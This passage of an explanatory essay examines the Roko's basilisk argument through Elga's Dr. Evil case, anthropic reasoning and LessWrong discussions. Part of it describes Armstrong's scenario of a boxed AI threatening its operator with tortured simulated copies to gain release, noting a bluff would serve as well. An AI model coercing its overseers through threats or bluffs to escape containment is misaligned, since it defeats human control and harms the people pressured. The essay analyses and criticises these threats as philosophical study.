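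The copies' evidence has to match Daniel's as well. The AI would have his preserved brain from 2040, so it would have to undo thirty years of changes and restore what he had forgotten since 2010. It might have to invent some of his memories. A copy with invented memories would not be in exactly the same state as the original, so Elga's principle would not apply.

A defender could use a looser principle, as Bostrom does, under which the experiences can differ as long as nothing in them helps a person work out whether they are simulated. A copy of Daniel that wrongly remembers a blue front door can't check the colour of the real one. Poor copies could therefore give people some reason to wonder whether they are simulated, although the copies might choose differently from the original.

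### Should he divide his confidence evenly?

Elga tries to prove that rationality requires an even division. He imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Only Al wakes if it lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still think there is a 10% chance that it landed heads.

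This leads to an even division. Let a be Al's confidence that he is Al in a similar case where both men wake whatever the coin does. If he then learns that the coin decided who would wake, his confidence in heads should become

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This equals 10% only if a is one half.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that the reasoning is circular. If Al starts 90% confident that he is Al, the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), so he should raise his confidence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already accepts the even division that Elga wants to prove. Azhar and colleagues report Elga's answer that the 10% figure could be a premise that is appealing in its own right. They don't find it appealing, but still think an even division is a reasonable default and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture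 more than he enjoys his plans.

Other philosophers object on different grounds. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, says that principles like Elga's usually involve confusing risk with uncertainty. A coin toss is a risk with a known probability, but Al may have no good reason to assign any exact probability to being the duplicate. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a mistake people make in a game with a prize behind one of three doors. After the player picks a door, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. Many players see no reason to switch to the remaining door, although switching wins two times in three.

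This dispute matters less for the basilisk than whether the copies exist. Suppose Daniel knows that there are 999 copies but considers himself ten times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy. His chance of being a copy is still 999 / 1,009, or about 99%. If there are no copies, his chance of being one is zero, however he divides his confidence.

### What the AI would gain

If the man choosing is a copy, it is not really 2010. The AI already exists, and he is choosing inside its computers. The punishment comes after his refusal, so there is no backward causation, and the AI punishes the same individual who refused. But then the AI is not punishing anyone for what they did before it existed. It does not punish the original Daniel, who refused in 2010.

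The copy's refusal also didn't harm the AI. His bank account was part of the simulation, so no researcher would have received any money even if he had donated everything in it. He could not have brought the AI into existence sooner, because it already existed and was simulating him.

Only the original person's money could have helped the AI, and by 2050 he has already given it or kept it. The copies can therefore be useful to the AI only if his choice depended on what the AI would do with them, and if he made the same choice as they do for the same reasons. But if he only feared that he might be a copy, he would have felt the same fear whether or not the AI later made any copies.

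Armstrong's AI is in a better position because its operator is still deciding, and the AI can gain its freedom if the real operator presses the button. But a convincing bluff would work just as well as actually copying the operator's mind, which would require far more information than a short text conversation provides.

Making the threat more frightening by adding copies quickly takes far more resources. Going from one copy to 999 raises the chance of being a copy from 50% to 99.9%, less than double, but takes 999 times as much computing power if each copy needs the same amount. In the earlier example, the AI lost 10 units by punishing one person and gained 20 on average from the extra help that sincerity brought. If it also lost 10 units for each copy it punished, it would lose 9,990 by punishing 999 copies, not counting the resources needed to run them up to the moment of choice.

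A policy of refusing blackmail would protect Daniel here too, provided he would refuse even when he thought he was probably a copy. An AI that wanted his help would then have no reason to run 999 simulations.

Unlike a search through bank records, this version requires simulation. To simulate a person's choice in 2010 about whether to donate, the AI would have to create a conscious mind that believes it is facing that choice. The AI could reward copies that donate instead of punishing copies that refuse, but the simulated donations would be useless to it either way.

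### Rival simulators

Elga was uncomfortable with his own conclusion because Dr. Evil could have protected himself. Before the message arrived, he could have filled his base with brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. If he had made 999 of them, 1,001 individuals would be reading the message, including the original Dr. Evil and the Force's duplicate. Dr. Evil's chance of being the duplicate would be about 0.1%, and his chance of being one of his own brains about 99.8%, so he should not surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of brains. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race".

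One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a kinder defence. The operator could resolve to ask a future friendly AI to spend a large part of a galaxy's resources simulating copies of this conversation. Simulated operators who kept the boxed AI locked up would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. If the operator could be relied on to do this, someone having the conversation would be much more likely to be in one of the friendly AI's simulations than in one of the few the boxed AI could run.

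The same problem affects Daniel's choice. Suppose one AI runs 999 copies of him and punishes those that refuse to donate, while another runs 9,990 and punishes those that donate. Including the original, there are 10,990 Daniels, so he has about a 9% chance of being in the first group and about a 91% chance of being in the second. If the punishments are equally bad, fear of punishment gives him a reason not to donate.

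The two kinds of AI may not be equally likely. An AI has an obvious reason to favour people who would help to create it. The reason to punish them is less obvious, but an AI might want to discourage people from funding its competitors or giving in to blackmail. Other AIs might run simulations for research and ignore donations. Bostrom suggested that if nobody can be sure of living outside a simulation, everyone has to consider that simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. A simulator with ordinary morals might think badly of someone who donated money to help create an AI that tortures people.

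Dr. Evil at least knows how many duplicates the Force has made and what it wants from them. Daniel doesn't know how many duplicates any future AI would make or what it would want from them, and he would need some idea of both before he could decide whether to donate based on a fear of being simulated.

### If nobody is blackmailing anyone

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, tries to avoid these problems of motive by leaving out blackmail. It treats the scenario as a factual question about which observer the reader is. The reader considers whether to do everything possible to create an observer who faces the same question and will suffer horribly if they answer no. The post suggests that yes looks safer, because a reader who answers no may have been created by someone who answered yes.

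The post then compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, with about 7 billion people, of whom perhaps one in 10,000 ever asks the question. In the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all thinking about it. The post uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. The chance that a random observer is thinking about the question is 0.0001 on the first hypothesis and nearly 1 on the second. Your thinking about it therefore favours the second by a factor of about 10,000.

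This factor multiplies the initial odds. Someone who initially gave the simulated universe one chance in a million would end up at about 1%, while someone who started at one in 10,000 would end up at about 50%. The post gives no reason for choosing either starting point.

The factor also depends on which group of observers you compare yourself with. If you count only people already thinking about the question, the chance is 1 under both hypotheses and the factor disappears. The post's author, who was new to this kind of reasoning, had read another post by Armstrong and suggested that filling the universe with similar observers might not make the author any likelier to be simulated, because each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is the author. None of the replies settled which approach was right.

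The worry would be stronger under the self-indication assumption, which gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers who would be in your position if it were true. If Daniel started with a 1% chance that 999 copies of him exist, he would multiply that 1% by 1,000, for himself and the copies, and the other 99% by one. His confidence that the copies exist would rise to about 91%. If the hypothesis had a million times as many copies, he would be almost certain of it without any new evidence. Bostrom and other critics object that this rule would let a philosopher settle questions about the size of the universe without looking at it.

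None of these rules supports answering yes in particular. A universe full of observers who will suffer if they answer yes would explain just as well why you are thinking about the question. The post admits that its reasoning favours any hypothesis under which most observers have exactly our thoughts, and that this may lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

The simulated universe also requires people outside it who answered yes and acted on it. One commenter argued that this is unlikely because people are lazy and human psychology cannot process this kind of blackmail, so nobody changes what they invest in AI because of the basilisk. But the same commenter had met two people who independently hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. Answering yes also means creating a conscious being who will suffer for giving the wrong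 answer, a moral problem that the post acknowledges only as a dilemma.

Another suggestion, credited to Rolf Nelson, was to threaten the AI in return. People could commit to building thousands of AIs that would simulate the whole situation and punish any AI that tortured simulated people. The post's author accepted that this might deter an AI, but pointed out that it would mean creating intelligent observers to punish them, which is what the basilisk does.

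When others replied that a rational agent would not carry out a useless threat, the author suggested a causal reason it might. An AI might suspect that it was in a simulation and that its simulators would punish it unless it punished others. A commenter answered that such an AI would try to please its simulators, who probably would not want it to spend time on people who had died long ago. The exception would be simulators who punish AIs for failing to punish people. Those simulators might fear simulators of their own, and the commenter imagined the chain continuing until the heat death of the universe, with the fear unfounded at every level.
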